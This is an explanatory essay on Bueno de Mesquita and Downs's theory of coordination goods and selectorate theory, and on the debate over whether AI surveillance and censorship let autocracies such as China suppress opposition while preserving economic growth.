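# Bueno de Mesquita and Downs on coordination goods, and the debate over AI and authoritarian rule

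## What coordination goods are and what the 2005 study found

Coordination goods are public goods that strongly affect whether political opponents can organize but affect economic growth relatively little. Examples include a free press and the right to demonstrate. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George W. Downs, political scientists at New York University, presented the idea to a general audience in *Development and Democracy* (2005), an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. (The Hoover Institution's *Richer but Not Freer* is a lightly edited reprint.) They used it to explain how an autocrat can stay in power for decades while the economy grows. In their account, the ruler supplies the roads, clinics and primary schools that growth needs but withholds what opponents need to organize. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask a version of the same question, since AI surveillance and censorship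 may change how hard it is for a government to withhold these goods.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs argued against modernization theory, the view that economic development tends to bring democracy. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset set out the theory in 1959. In its simplest form, growth produces an educated and entrepreneurial middle class, which eventually demands control over its own fate, and even a repressive government finally gives in. Almost all the richest countries were democracies, which seemed to confirm the theory. But by 2005 China had grown explosively for 25 years with little political change, and Russia's economy had improved while the Kremlin tightened political control. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs thought the link between development and liberal democracy was "actually quite weak" and that growth now tended to help autocracies last longer, so they did not treat China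 and Russia as exceptions. They also pointed out that Lipset himself had warned that the process depended on circumstances particular to Western Europe, a warning his followers forgot.

In their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory, which holds that leaders choose policies to keep the support of the group they need to stay in office. A leader draws this group, the winning coalition (W), from a pool called the selectorate (S). Under a directly elected president, S is roughly all adults and W is half of them; in a military junta, W may be a few officers. A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as padded contracts, or with public goods, which everyone enjoys. Private goods cost little when the coalition is small but too much when it is large, so autocrats can rely on them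 more than democrats can. Supporters are also more loyal when the coalition is small and the selectorate is large, because one who defects to a challenger has only a W-in-S chance of a lasting place in the new ruler's coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs don't use these terms in their essay, but the autocrat they describe, who keeps "a contented constituency of power brokers and military leaders", clearly depends on a small winning coalition.

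### Escaping the growth trap

At first, growth helps the ruler. Tax revenue rises, the government can cope better with a recession or a natural disaster, and satisfied citizens are less inclined to support a change of regime. Later, growth becomes a danger to the ruler, because governing a richer country brings greater rewards and more people have the time, education and money to go into politics.

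To win political power, these potential rivals still have to spread information, recruit, choose leaders and plan together, which political scientists call strategic coordination. Growth makes all of this easier. It draws people into cities, improves communications, and pays for education, which gives an opposition more capable recruits. This is how growth was supposed to lead to democracy, but a ruler can interrupt the process by making strategic coordination so difficult that the rivals whom growth creates stay unorganized.

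Firms, workers and researchers also need to communicate and cooperate to produce and trade. A ruler who stifles this economic coordination loses growth and may bring down the regime. The ruler therefore has to hinder strategic coordination without hindering economic coordination "too dramatically". Bueno de Mesquita and Downs claim only that a ruler can keep the economic harm from suppression to a tolerable level.

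Bueno de Mesquita and Downs argue that governments learned by trial and error to restrict only some public goods. Until the 1980s, many dictatorships in Asia and Africa suppressed public goods of every kind and undermined their own economies, and Myanmar and Zimbabwe were still doing so in 2005. The governments of China, Russia and Vietnam found that they could ration coordination goods and keep supplying the rest. In the Hoover Institution reprint, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs define coordination goods as public goods that "critically affect the ability of political opponents to coordinate" but have "relatively little impact on economic growth".

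Four types of coordination goods matter most. Political rights cover free speech and the rights to organize and demonstrate peacefully. More general human rights cover freedom from arbitrary arrest and physical abuse, nondiscrimination, and the right to travel at home and abroad. A diverse and largely unregulated press lets separate groups discover their common interests. Accessible higher education, including graduate training, teaches people to communicate and organize and enlarges the pool of possible opposition leaders.

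Public transportation, health care, primary education and national defense are not coordination goods. A ruler who withholds them does substantial damage to growth and public opinion but gains little safety. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs concede that the distinction is one of degree, since most public goods help an opposition at least somewhat. Cost is not the reason for withholding coordination goods, whatever governments may claim. Most cost no more than other public goods, and a state can spend more on jamming broadcasts or pursuing dissidents than it would by leaving them alone.

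The essay's cases include China and Russia. The Chinese government periodically blocked Google's English-language news service and made Microsoft bar words such as "freedom" and "democracy" from its blogging software. It kept the internet running but set up a special police unit for it and limited the number of gateways through which traffic could enter the country. In Russia, President Vladimir Putin put all the national television networks under strict government control and in October 2003 engineered the arrest of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a prominent critic. The arrest is a less clear example than Bueno de Mesquita and Downs suggest, because Khodorkovsky ran the oil company Yukos and his prosecution gave investors a reason to worry about their own property.

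### The study of 150 countries

For evidence, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs examined the provision of public goods in about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. They report four findings:

1. Regimes that supply coordination goods are significantly less likely to survive. Supplying other public goods either makes no difference to survival or improves it.
2. Autocrats suppress coordination goods much more consistently than other public goods. Fidel Castro improved Cuban health care and Kim Jong Il's government pushed literacy above 95 percent, both at little political risk, while both kept coordination goods scarce.
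3. The more a government suppresses coordination goods, the longer the lag between economic growth and liberal democracy.
4. Except at the highest levels of per capita income, a country can achieve and sustain significant growth while its government suppresses these goods. A regime that manages both is more likely to survive and less likely to democratize.

The last finding has an exception for the richest countries, and the meaning of that exception is still disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs also say that democratization becomes less likely for at least five to ten years, but that they could not tell from their data whether growth pushes regimes toward democracy in the longer run.

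Allowing a free press and ensuring civil liberties reduce an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year "by about 15 to 20 percent". Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 90 percent chance of surviving any given year, and so about a 59 percent chance of lasting five years. A 15 percent cut lowers the yearly chance to 76.5 percent, which more than doubles the yearly risk of falling, from 10 to 23.5 percent. The chance of lasting five years drops to about 26 percent. With a 20 percent cut, the yearly chance is 72 percent and the five-year chance is about 19 percent.

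Bueno de Mesquita and Downs do not say whether they mean percent or percentage points. For a regime this secure the difference is slight, since taking 15 points from 90 leaves a 75 percent chance of surviving each year and about a 24 percent chance of surviving five years. The difference is larger for weaker regimes. From a baseline of 60 percent, a 15 percent reduction leaves 51 percent, while a 15-point reduction leaves 45 percent.

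The essay gives results without a model or tables, so readers cannot check the estimate from it alone. The technical version is presumably "Strategic Coordination, Public Goods, and Political Survival", a 2006 New York University working paper by Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later cite as their source for the concept. Without the model and tables, it is hard to know how far to read the result as cause and effect. A free press may bring a regime down, but a regime that is already failing may also lose its hold on the press, and either process would produce the correlation. The 15 to 20 percent figure refers to press freedom and civil liberties "in particular", and the essay has no comparable figure for higher education.

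### Suppress or supply

The formal theory came a few years later. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added the threat of revolt to selectorate theory. Their leader buys public goods, g, and gives private goods, z, to each of W supporters. The money comes from taxes and from what the authors call free resources, R, such as oil rents and foreign aid, which arrive whether or not citizens work. In slightly altered notation the budget is

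R + N·t·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

where N is the number of taxpayers, t the tax rate, f(g) the output of each taxpayer and p the price of public goods. Output rises with g because healthy, informed and mobile people produce more. Whatever the leader does not spend is a cushion against challengers.

Some public goods also help people rebel. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these "core public goods" and list freedom of assembly, free speech, a free press and transparent government. Let q(g) be the probability that a revolt succeeds, V the value to citizens of a successful revolution, v(g) the value of living on under the present government's public goods, and k the cost of rebelling. Simplified, people stay at home as long as

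q(g) × [V − v(g)] ≤ k

A leader who fears revolt can reduce the left-hand side by supplying more public goods, so that people have less to gain from revolt, or by supplying fewer, so that they have less chance of winning. The authors call these responses expansion and contraction. Governments are most exposed to revolt when they supply enough public goods for people to organize but too few to satisfy them. In the authors' numerical example, with a selectorate of 10,000, revolt threatens a leader whose coalition numbers between 39 and 662. The leader does better by contracting if the coalition numbers 494 or fewer, and by expanding if it is larger.

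A leader's source of revenue affects this choice. Contraction shrinks the economy, which hurts a leader who relies on taxes far more than one who relies on oil or aid. Data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994 are consistent with this. Where unrest was rising and the coalition was smallest, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall in core public goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. There was no such effect in systems with large coalitions. The index used to measure core public goods is crude. It combines a civil liberties score with the number of radios, the number of general strikes and whether the government reports its tax revenue, and general strikes are also part of the measure of unrest. The authors report similar results with the civil liberties score alone, which removes most of that concern.

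In 2010, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested something closer to the 2005 claim in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. They measured one coordination good, press freedom, using ratings from Freedom House, an American monitoring group. In countries with small coalitions, one step up the three-point scale, say from "not free" to "partially free", raised the level of protests, strikes, riots and revolutions slightly more than a serious earthquake did. An increase of one standard deviation in such unrest over three years raised a small-coalition leader's risk of losing office by about 20 to 30 percent, but this estimate was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for repression. There is therefore evidence that a freer press increases unrest under autocrats, and weaker evidence that this unrest removes them from office.

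The same paper is in some tension with the 2005 definition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that suppressing coordination goods also reduces people's ability "to coordinate economically" and so lowers productivity, which makes it viable mainly for leaders with income other than direct taxation. This account fits Russia, which has oil income, more easily than China, whose government depends heavily on taxing a productive economy. Yet Bueno de Mesquita and Downs had called China emblematic. Both positions can be true if the loss is real but small enough for a fast-growing economy to absorb. Neither text includes an estimate of how much growth a government gives up.

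Later work suggests that this rationing tightens over time. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find that the longer leaders rule, the fewer public goods and freedoms they supply, and the larger the share of rewards they give as private benefits.

### The dispute over coalition size

Clarke and Stone's "Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival" (2008) seriously challenges the statistics in the 2003 book. Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated, at about 0.8, and Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors wanted to show that coalition size was responsible for the effects they found. They therefore replaced each country's democracy score with the part of it that the sizes of the coalition and selectorate could not predict. Clarke and Stone proved that this gives the same biased estimate as leaving democracy out, because it attributes everything the two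 have in common to coalition size. When they put the actual scores back, 28 of 70 coefficients lost significance and another 5 became significant with the opposite sign. For government spending, the coefficient on coalition size went from 2.32 to −4.47.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) conceded the criticism of their method but maintained their conclusion. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, they ran new tests without the disputed procedure. Coalition size was significant in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variance than the remaining aspects of democracy.

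All of this concerns coalition size, not coordination goods. Civil liberties appear only as an expected result of a large coalition, and Clarke and Stone did not examine whether a free press shortens an autocracy's life. The later work on revolt does use coalition size but does not depend on it heavily, since Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found much the same pattern in core public goods when they used an ordinary democracy score instead.

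### Conditions on aid

The 2005 essay ends with advice to donors. The World Bank attached conditions to its loans, such as spending on infrastructure, health care or literacy, in the belief that growth and then democracy would follow. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs thought such investments "just as likely to extend rather than shorten the reigns of illiberal governments". They wanted donors to keep these conditions and add coordination goods, so that an autocrat would have to accept modest reforms, such as a freer press, more freedom of assembly and wider access to higher education, before receiving aid. They also advised anyone measuring democratic progress in the Middle East to look less at elections and more at how tightly governments control the media and how safely people can demonstrate.

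This would be hard to carry out because, by their own survival finding, a ruler who agrees to such terms agrees to a shorter expected time in office. The money has to be worth more to the ruler than the lost security, and a government that does not need the loan can refuse. Another problem, according to the later model, is that aid is itself a free resource. Among countries facing a threat of revolt, those with more aid tended to democratize only if their coalitions were already fairly broad. In countries with narrower coalitions, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that aid on average held democratization back, though the effect was not statistically significant in one of their two main specifications.

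### Does the category hold?

Because "relatively little impact on economic growth" is part of the definition, the argument can become circular. If withholding a good turns out to damage growth, then it was not a coordination good, so no evidence could refute the claim that autocrats can withhold coordination goods and still grow their economies. Researchers can test whether the four named types fit the definition, though a type may fit in one economy and not in another. Unrestricted access to foreign websites matters less to a country that depends on sewing shirts than to one that depends on research, so a good can stop meeting the definition as the economy changes, even if it remains just as useful to an opposition.

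Chinese universities are the obvious test of the essay's argument. The number of regular undergraduates nearly tripled in the five years before the essay appeared, from 5.56 million in 2000 to 15.62 million in 2005, and reached 20.21 million in 2008, according to the official series *Number of Enrolment of Schools of All Types and Level*. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Basic Statistics on Students by Level and Type of Education (2005)* lists 5.04 million new entrants in 2005. The gross enrollment rate, which compares students of any age with the size of the age group that normally attends, was about 21 percent that year. By 2025 it had reached 61.3 percent, according to the official education communiqué, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026). Most of that rise came after 2012. The education minister, Huai Jinpeng, said the rate had more than doubled since then, as reported in Xinhua's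 *China delivering world's largest high-quality education system* (2026).

China, the government that best exemplified the strategy, was supplying higher education, one of the four goods, on an enormous scale, and political liberalization did not follow. Perhaps higher education had become essential to Chinese growth, in which case it no longer meets the definition of a coordination good. Or perhaps a state can admit millions of students and still control what they read and whom they meet, in which case access to a university was never the threat. Either way, higher education fits poorly with press freedom and the right to assemble, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith leave it off their own list of core public goods. The case for treating information and assembly as coordination goods is stronger, and the economic cost of restricting them depends on how well a government can tell political communication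 from the ordinary business of firms and researchers.

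## The case that AI helps autocrats withhold coordination goods without losing growth

The tools of control that Bueno de Mesquita and Downs described in 2005 were fairly indiscriminate. When a government blocks a foreign news site, exporters and engineers lose it along with dissidents, and police who cannot tell the organizers of a protest from the onlookers have to clear the whole street. Many writers on AI expect it to reduce this harm to other people, because software can scan every message and compare every face, which lets officials act against a few people without disrupting everyone else's business. If they are right, a ruler can now hinder strategic coordination with much less harm to economic coordination.

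AI may make control cheaper, because a government needs fewer people to read posts and watch screens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of mass surveillance. AI may also make control more precise, so that it disrupts less ordinary business. Growth depends mainly on precision, because a government with a cheap but imprecise system could afford to use it everywhere and might do more economic harm than before.

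### Speech, assembly and arrest

Online speech is the clearest example of the argument. In the early years of the Chinese internet, human reviewers at government agencies and technology companies read posts and deleted those they judged political. By 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, far too many for this method. Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, explains that platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin now use software that scans text, photos and videos in real time and can block sensitive material before it spreads. Human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases.

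Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, gives an example of how narrow this filtering can be. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". The message stayed on the sender's desktop but vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. A second user tried the same phrase with the same result. The app kept working for everything else, including business.

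Repression itself also weakens the software, which is trained on examples of dissent. Those examples become scarcer when people who fear punishment censor themselves or switch to puns, homophones and euphemisms. Scholars call this the "authoritarian data problem". Posts from X or Facebook are only a partial substitute, because people inside China write about politics differently. When people protested against strict COVID-19 rules by holding up blank sheets of paper, the authorities were slow to respond to a form of dissent they had not seen before.

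Law is also unsure that AI has saved the Chinese government much money. A Taiwanese institute estimated China's spending on "stability maintenance", or public security, at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. That estimate is too old to show what AI has saved since.

Most of these weaknesses let dissent through. That counts against the claim that AI gives a ruler reliable control, but it doesn't show that filtering harms business. Law gives no figures on how often the filters block a supplier's question or a researcher's search, which we would need to judge that harm. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that a government that tries to catch more dissent will generally also flag more harmless people.

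To control assembly, autocrats hope to use AI to find organizers before a crowd forms. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) report in *AI-tocracy* that local governments in China appear to use facial recognition to identify new faces at a protest, follow suspicious people in their daily lives and deter others from joining. A city that can do this has less need to close streets or ban gatherings.

Freedom from arbitrary arrest fits the argument less well, because the ruler withholds it with or without AI. But AI may change how many people feel threatened. Mass terror frightens investors and scientists who have no interest in politics, while monitoring and selective detention mainly frighten people who are interested in politics. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, calls the second approach low-intensity repression. She told The Wire China that AI and facial recognition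 had been "huge" in making it possible, and that the highly visible killings and beatings of the Mao era were bad for growth and innovation.

### Wright and Lind on wealth under control

Nicholas Wright, a neuroscientist who works on security policy, made the general case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018. He developed it in his introduction to *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (2019), a volume by Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues that he edited for Air University Press, a US Air Force publisher. He writes that for decades most observers believed a large industrial country could make its people rich only as a liberal democracy. He argues that AI lets governments monitor, understand and control citizens far more effectively, and so offers big, economically advanced countries a plausible way to "make their citizens rich while maintaining control over them". In his view, liberal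 democracy had faced no such rival since the Soviet collapse.

Wright's claim goes further than the 2005 finding, which made an exception for the richest countries. He is writing about advanced economies, so he is in effect predicting that AI will weaken or remove that exception. This is a forecast, and he does not estimate how much growth a government would keep. In the volume's prefaces, Alexus Grynkewich, a US general, writes that surveillance with AI still needs extensive human involvement and a lot of data preparation, and Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, thinks Russia lacks the capacity and the political structures to copy China.

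In *Autocracy 2.0* (2025), Lind tries to explain growth that has already happened. She argues that China became a leading innovator through "smart authoritarianism", which keeps political control while limiting the economic damage from repression. She starts from what the political scientist Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma. The free movement of people and information helps an economy innovate but also helps a ruler's rivals, while censorship and repression hold back both. Huntington thought a ruler had to choose between innovation and control, but Lind argues that China's leaders found a workable balance, partly by studying Singapore.

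Lind told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, that a government following this strategy will "leave some economic growth, some innovation on the table". It also has to keep adjusting, which she compares to a sailor pulling in or letting out a sail as the wind changes. Her main example is Xi's crackdown on technology companies. The crackdown began in 2020 and destroyed a great deal of wealth, and the government has eased up considerably since 2023, as she writes in *How China achieved innovation without freedom* (2025). She guesses that Xi knew the crackdown would hurt the economy and accepted the loss.

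The crackdown fits poorly with the idea that better targeting protects growth. The government knew exactly whom it was targeting, and the damage was large because the targets were so important to the economy. AI can help police find a person, but it does not stop a ruler from choosing a target whose punishment hurts the economy. Lind's account is also hard to test if both the crackdown and the retreat count as evidence for it. A crackdown that the government never reversed and that left Chinese firms far behind would be evidence against it.

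Lind's China also differs from the autocracy in the 2005 essay, where the ruler keeps higher education and independent media scarce. In her account, smart authoritarians allow universities, private media and nongovernmental organizations but withhold their independence and keep them under control. These institutions supply some of the information that autocrats usually lack, and universities train the engineers that the economy needs. This helps explain how China could expand its universities so quickly without political liberalization.

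AI's contribution is less clear. Lind notes that Singapore's government has survived with smart authoritarianism since 1960, mostly without modern AI, and China's economy was growing fast long before its police had facial recognition. The strategy therefore doesn't require AI, though AI may make it easier. When Hendrix asked about AI's effect, Lind thought the question was still open. Some people had expected censorship to hold back Chinese language models by limiting their training data. She pointed out that the Chinese government has far more facial-recognition data than democracies do, but concluded only that autocracies "don't seem to be disadvantaged".

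### Bequelin's objections

In *The Perfect Dictatorship?*, a June 2026 review of Lind's book, Nicholas Bequelin questions whether "low-intensity" describes China at all. Bequelin, a China analyst at Yale Law School and a former regional director at Amnesty International, cites the United Nations' conclusion that the crackdown in Xinjiang may have amounted to crimes against humanity. He also cites the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that the Chinese state now acts before people reach the streets, so there is less visible violence but not necessarily less repression.

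He also doubts that China tolerates innovation mainly for growth. To loosen control safely, a government has to know what is happening in society, and the technology that provides this information also strengthens the police. On this reading, China may be "perfecting its system of surveillance and social control" as much as making room for innovators. Finally, he doubts that one formula explains China's rise. China became a cheap exporter just as trade was globalizing, and it had a huge domestic market and a large diaspora of entrepreneurs. South Korea and Taiwan modernized in similar ways under different kinds of government.

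Lind answers some of this in earlier articles and interviews. She acknowledges "enormous brutality", mentions Xinjiang and Tibet, and notes that officials hire thugs for some of the violence so that they can deny responsibility. By low intensity she means less open violence than under Mao, which is compatible with Pei's argument. But the term describes repression as most of the country experiences it, and Xinjiang shows that the same government will use mass detention where it thinks it needs to. Her reply on causes is weaker. China's record shows that innovation and tight control can coexist, which is her central claim, but not how much of the success came from smart authoritarianism and how much from the other advantages on Bequelin's list.

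### When repression pays for innovation

The best quantitative evidence comes from *AI-tocracy*, by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It examines whether facial recognition helps the Chinese government control unrest, and whether the government's purchases help the firms that make the technology.

They measured unrest using 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. To measure purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts and matched them to 7,837 facial-recognition firms. This gave them 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies, and 6,557 with other public bodies such as hospitals and schools. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.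 They measured innovation by counting the software these firms registered with the government.

Beraja and colleagues first examined how police responded to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else, such as a local boom, could have caused both. To address this, they isolated the part of unrest that they could predict from the weather, which affects whether people turn out to protest. They combined 18 weather measures with one another and with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, then used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors. The method assumes that these conditions affect police purchases only through unrest.

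This method raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. But it splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24, so the true effect may be closer to the estimate from the simpler method. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs, which fits the claim that AI saves labor.

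The harder question is whether the technology works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. The authors asked instead whether the same protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in places that already had more of the technology. In simplified form, their main estimate is

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × AI stock) + other terms

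where each variable is in standard deviations from its average and the AI stock is what police had bought up to the previous quarter. If a prefecture has an average stock, weather that is one standard deviation more favorable to protest goes with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. If its stock is one standard deviation above average, the figure is 0.69, about a quarter less. The reduction is only marginally significant in this version and somewhat firmer once the authors control for population. It is larger where police also bought cameras, while cameras alone had no such effect.

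Facial recognition that hospitals, schools and other nonsecurity bodies bought made no significant difference to unrest. This counts against the explanation that well-run cities both buy more technology and have less unrest. Places with more surveillance might also suppress more news of protests, but the authors reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. The authors also found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. On balance, this is good evidence that the technology reduced local unrest. It does not show that AI keeps the government in power, and the authors say they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

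They then followed firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of these were for commercial customers, such as a visual recognition system for shops. The split is rough because the model that sorted software by customer had a median accuracy of 72 percent. Firms with these police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from a nonsecurity body, a large difference in an industry where few firms export.

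Firms with police contracts produced about 5.5 more commercial products over two years than firms that won nonsecurity contracts in places with similar levels of unrest. After the researchers adjusted for firm size and contract value, the gap fell to about 2 and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this adjustment removes too much, since money is one of the ways a contract helps. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, the adjusted gap was about 1.6 and was significant. Police contracts probably have some special value, such as access to surveillance data, but part of the benefit may be money that another agency could have spent.

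If the finding holds, it goes beyond the 2005 argument, in which suppression had a tolerable economic cost. In *AI-tocracy*, repression adds to the output of an advanced industry. Unrest leads police to buy software, the purchases help firms improve it, and better software helps police prevent unrest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a self-sustaining cycle, because surveillance AI "strengthens rather than undermines economic productivity in the AI sector".

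Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other facial-recognition firms lost out, but they could not tell whether the boom drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI or from other industries. They also did not measure the harm that surveillance and censorship did to everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) combines two effects in one framework. Surveillance produces data that AI firms can use, while repression can make the wider economy less innovative. The net effect on growth could be positive or negative, and figures for one industry cannot show which.

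### Selling the tools abroad

Other autocrats may not need an AI industry of their own. For the 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected data on 1,636 international surveillance AI deals made between 2008 and 2021. Among the 100 largest economies, China made 238 export deals with 83 countries, and the United States made 211 with 57.

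Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports did not show this difference. Unlike mature democracies, autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of greater unrest, and their purchases had not been rising beforehand. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions.

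The data come largely from company announcements, and American firms may not have disclosed sales to repressive governments. Beraja and colleagues reran their comparisons between China and other exporters without the United States and got similar results. The number of deals is also weak evidence of what a government did with the equipment. The important difference for the coordination-goods argument is that a country that imports surveillance AI gains control without gaining an AI industry. The link between repression and innovation in *AI-tocracy* depends on domestic firms, so importing countries still face the old question of whether the government can use these tools without harming the rest of the economy.

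### Links to the 2005 essay

These arguments closely resemble Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's, but writing on AI seems to cite their 2005 essay only rarely. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and colleagues, cites Lipset's 1959 article but not the 2005 essay. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* cites Bueno de Mesquita and coauthors, but for the idea that rulers spend public money to win over a narrow elite and prevent a coup. That idea comes from selectorate theory and does not depend on coordination goods.

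Lind and Wright make parallel arguments. Lind told The Wire China that a dictator has to keep a "selectorate" of supporters happy with private goods. This is close to Bueno de Mesquita's vocabulary, but she did not name him, and she credits the underlying dilemma to Huntington. Wright presents his claim as contrary to what most political observers believed and does not use the term "coordination goods". *AI-tocracy* comes closest in substance, with evidence on one of the goods, assembly. It measures what surveillance does to unrest and to software firms, but does not test whether the freedom to assemble fits the 2005 definition.

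## The case that AI leaves autocrats with the same dilemma

Critics of this view mostly accept that AI makes surveillance faster and cheaper, but they doubt that it lets a ruler withhold coordination goods without harmful consequences. Detection systems still flag harmless people, frightened citizens still hide what the ruler needs to know, and police and soldiers still have to act on what the cameras record. Most of these critics write about political control and say little about growth, so the economic side of their arguments is largely inference.

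### False alarms

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Jason Anastasopoulos of the University of Georgia and Jie (Jason) Lian of Harvard, describes a tradeoff between two kinds of error in systems that look for threats. Such a system in effect gives each person or message a score, and officials choose the score at which they act. If they lower this threshold, they catch more opponents but also wrongly flag more harmless people and messages (false positives). Raising it has the opposite effect. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They don't cite Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, but the choice is a close parallel, since a low threshold disrupts ordinary life and a high one leaves opponents free to organize.

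The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. Suppose it is right 99 percent of the time about threats and harmless people alike. It catches about ten threats, but it also flags 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flag in a thousand is right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

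p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of people who are threats, s the share of threats that the system catches, and f the share of harmless people it wrongly flags. When p is one in 100,000, most flags will be wrong unless f is also tiny.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." If the police ran a second check on everyone the first one flagged, and it was just as accurate but made its mistakes independently, the false flags would fall from 10,000 to about 100. A third such check would leave about one.

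| Independent checks | Threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | about 100 | about 1 in 11 |
| 3 | 9.7 | about 1 | about 9 in 10 |

Real checks are rarely this independent. Two text filters trained on the same censored posts will wrongly flag the same joke, and a lawyer who represents dissidents may look suspicious in her messages, contacts and movements. If the second check cleared only half of the harmless people, 5,000 would remain and about one flag in 500 would be correct. A face match combined with phone location should do better, because a stranger who looks like an organizer is unlikely to be carrying the organizer's phone. Better AI can therefore help a lot when it adds a new kind of evidence.

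Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument about adaptation is stronger. Once people know which signals the police look for, they stop sending them. They leave their phones at home or move to private chats, and a model trained on last month's behavior misses those people. Adding more checks won't find opponents whom the first check missed.

Governments also use human review as a second check. Law describes leaked material on surveillance systems that China exports, in which analysts review the software's alerts and adjust its sensitivity. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect such review to become a bottleneck, but that depends on how often the system produces alerts. If an officer needs 15 minutes for each alert, 10,000 alerts take 2,500 hours, or a little over a year's work for one person. Any police force responsible for a million people could manage that. If 10,000 new alerts arrived every day, reviewing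 them would occupy more than 300 officers full time.

The police also don't have to scan everyone. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects. According to The Signal (2023), Russian authorities first used facial recognition to find people who had joined demonstrations, and after the invasion of Ukraine they began to intercept protesters before they could demonstrate. The people the police want are not rare on a list of known protesters. If half of those on the list plan to protest, and a system is only 90 percent accurate, nine in ten of the people it flags will be planning to protest. But such a list leaves out people who have never protested before, and a great many of them join a mass uprising.

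Surveillance may also deter dissent without detecting much of it. Citizens censor themselves if they think the state might be watching, whether or not it is. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time, but they argue that this obedience is fragile. Citizens hide their grievances, so the ruler mistakes silence for support, and when citizens see the system fail, their fear can turn to anger.

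For the last step they cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Those experiments tested whether people would use an algorithm's forecasts, which is very different from whether they fear the police. Visible errors may embarrass the government, or they may frighten people who had thought they were safe. But people have less reason to obey if the system punishes obedient people too.

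### China's health codes

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case is China's "zero covid" policy. The Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a change of color could stop someone from traveling, entering public places or leaving home. Some people received red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from traveling to a protest about their money.

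In October that year, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, the blank-paper protests against the lockdowns broke out in several cities. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026) that these protests grew despite heavy online censorship and surveillance. On December 7 the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, and officials started to stress that the virus had weakened. The authorities also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this kind of swing "threshold whiplash".

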